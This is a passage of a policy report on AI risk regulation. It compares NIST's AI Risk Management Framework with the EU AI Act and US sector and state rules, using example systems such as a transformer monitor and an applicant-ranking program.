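So the same chip is either 76.9% or more than 99.999% reliable. The second figure matters more for safety, but the firm should report both because the first shows how heavily the monitor depends on the reloads.

None of the 72 outcomes specifically concerns chip faults, so the firm has to work out for itself where its fault injection results belong, as it does in the EU. They would fit under Measure 2.6, because the definition of reliability is broad enough to include chip faults and the measure mentions response times for failures.

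### Revisions since 2023

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the framework's page, which now carries a notice about the revision, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction could affect Govern 3.1, which recommends diverse teams, but it gives no reason to change the framework's outcomes on reliability and safety testing.

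The most relevant addition for the monitor is NIST's planned guide, or "profile", for AI in critical infrastructure. So far it exists only as an April 2026 concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). One of the note's examples is a plant monitoring system that watches for conditions outside the range in which it has been verified. The profile will also cover fail-safe operation, old equipment and the need for predictable behaviour. It is mainly for companies that run infrastructure, which could use it to tell suppliers what they need. The monitor's maker might therefore first encounter the profile as a clause in a grid company's contract.

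NIST has also drafted a general method for designing tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in which an organisation builds an evaluation around its own objectives in four stages. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The public comment period ended on 6 October 2026. The method could help a firm plan its tests, but the firm still decides what to test for.

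A third draft offers templates for public documentation of AI. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST plans to pass the final version to a standards organisation.

### Reusing the results in an EU file

A US firm that has applied the framework to its monitor would already have much of the evidence it needs to sell in Europe:

| NIST outcome | Output | Place in Annex IV |
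|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | Intended purpose and setting | Point 1 |
| Measure 2.1 and 2.3 | Test sets, metrics and results in realistic conditions | Point 2(g) |
| Measure 2.5 | Limits on where the results apply | Point 3 |
| Map 5.1 | Likelihood and size of each harm | Point 5 |
| Manage 1.4 | Remaining risks to customers and users | Point 5 |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring plan | Point 9 |

The firm would have to check each item against the European rules before using it, including the rules on signed test reports and thresholds set in advance. It would also have to replace its own risk tolerance with a judgement that it can defend to an authority. Its American risk assessment may be too broad, because NIST's definition of safety includes danger to property and the environment, while the draft European standard counts such damage only if it can affect people.

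None of this gives the firm a presumption of conformity, which comes only from European standards or specifications adopted for the Act. NIST's framework is neither, and the firm should list it under point 7 of Annex IV as one of the methods it used.

NIST has published a table that links the framework's outcomes to clauses of a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which gives firms certified to that standard some help in matching the documents. A firm can use the table with the comparison in the draft of EN 18286 to trace an American outcome to a European clause, but the outcome and the clause may cover the same subject without requiring the same thing.

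### What binds developers in the United States

The US has no general counterpart to the EU's conformity assessment. A developer's obligations before deployment depend on the sector, the state and sometimes the city.

| System | Before use in the EU | Before use in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Software that marks tumours | Assessment by a notified body | Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
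| Applicant-ranking program | Internal control | No general federal assessment, but an independent bias audit in New York City |
| Transformer monitor | Internal control | No AI assessment |

The manufacturer of the tumour software would usually have to show the FDA that the software is as safe and effective as a similar device already legally on the market. The FDA can also approve planned changes in advance, much as the EU AI Act allows for pre-determined changes.

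New York City is stricter than the EU on the ranking program in one way, because employers there may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it wouldn't reveal that the program ranks older applicants unfairly. Federal discrimination law does cover age, but it generally applies after the harm has happened.

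US grid companies must follow mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage network, including rules on maintaining and testing protection equipment. The standards apply to the grid company, not the monitor's maker.

Banking is another example of sector oversight. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has published a framework for examining how they use AI, including in credit decisions. OCC (2026) covers risk classification, testing, documentation and independent challenge. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term federal agencies have been adopting since an executive order of 29 September 2026. NIST is making the same change in its publications, so a document about "SI" may concern ordinary software.

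Some states regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and, by the time they release a new model, a report about it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These laws don't cover the small firms behind the monitor and the ranking program.

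Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 law covered high-risk systems used for important decisions about people, such as hiring, and required deployers to do impact assessments. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed NIST's framework or a comparable one. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 while they debated changes, so developers should check the current text rather than rely on summaries of the original.

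The newest federal commitments are voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

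### The bill to make federal agencies use the framework

The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in March 2026, would make parts of the framework binding within the federal government. It would require NIST to write minimum requirements for AI that agencies or their contractors use, and to keep them consistent with the framework where practicable. NIST would submit the requirements that were ready to the Secretary of Commerce, who can make such standards compulsory for agencies. National security systems would be exempt.

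The bill would also have NIST develop standards for testing the AI that agencies buy, and the general standards would have to "enable conformity assessment" as far as practicable. The bill would add these requirements in a new section of the 2020 Act, which is further evidence that the Act doesn't already contain them.

If the bill became law, the monitor's maker could still sell to a private grid company without meeting any of these standards. It would probably have to meet them to sell to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that runs its own transmission network. A customer that large might be enough reason for a small supplier to build every monitor to the federal standard.

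### Voluntary or mandatory

Industry's main argument for the voluntary approach is that AI systems differ too much for fixed test methods. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, praised NIST for planning a general testing standard that would help practitioners design suitable tests "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". Its members would have to pay for mandatory tests, but the argument has merit. A rule requiring every provider to inject single-bit faults, for example, would have locked in a method that misrepresents many real chip defects.

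NIST also depends on companies to share what they know. Tabassi credited the agency's open and collaborative way of working for the wide use of its guidance, and companies may well be less candid with an agency that can fine them. The EU's experience also offers some support, since the EU made the duties law before the standards existed and then had to postpone those duties.

These are mostly arguments about how to test, and they don't show that a company should be free to skip testing. Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act already require tests and an appropriate result but let the provider choose the method. TechNet's objection is therefore stronger against a detailed technical rule than against the Act's general duties.

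The best argument for a legal duty is that the people at risk often have no say in the purchase. A grid company can demand test results from the monitor's maker, but residents near the substation can't, and neither can an applicant who doesn't know that a program ranked her. FRA's interviews with providers and deployers also suggest that companies don't reliably look for such harms on their own.

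Voluntary guidance can acquire legal force indirectly. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that a related NIST draft on cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. If the monitor failed and a fire injured someone, the victim's lawyer might ask why the maker had ignored Measure 2.6. That possibility gives careful firms a reason to follow the framework, but a court would consider the question only after the fire.
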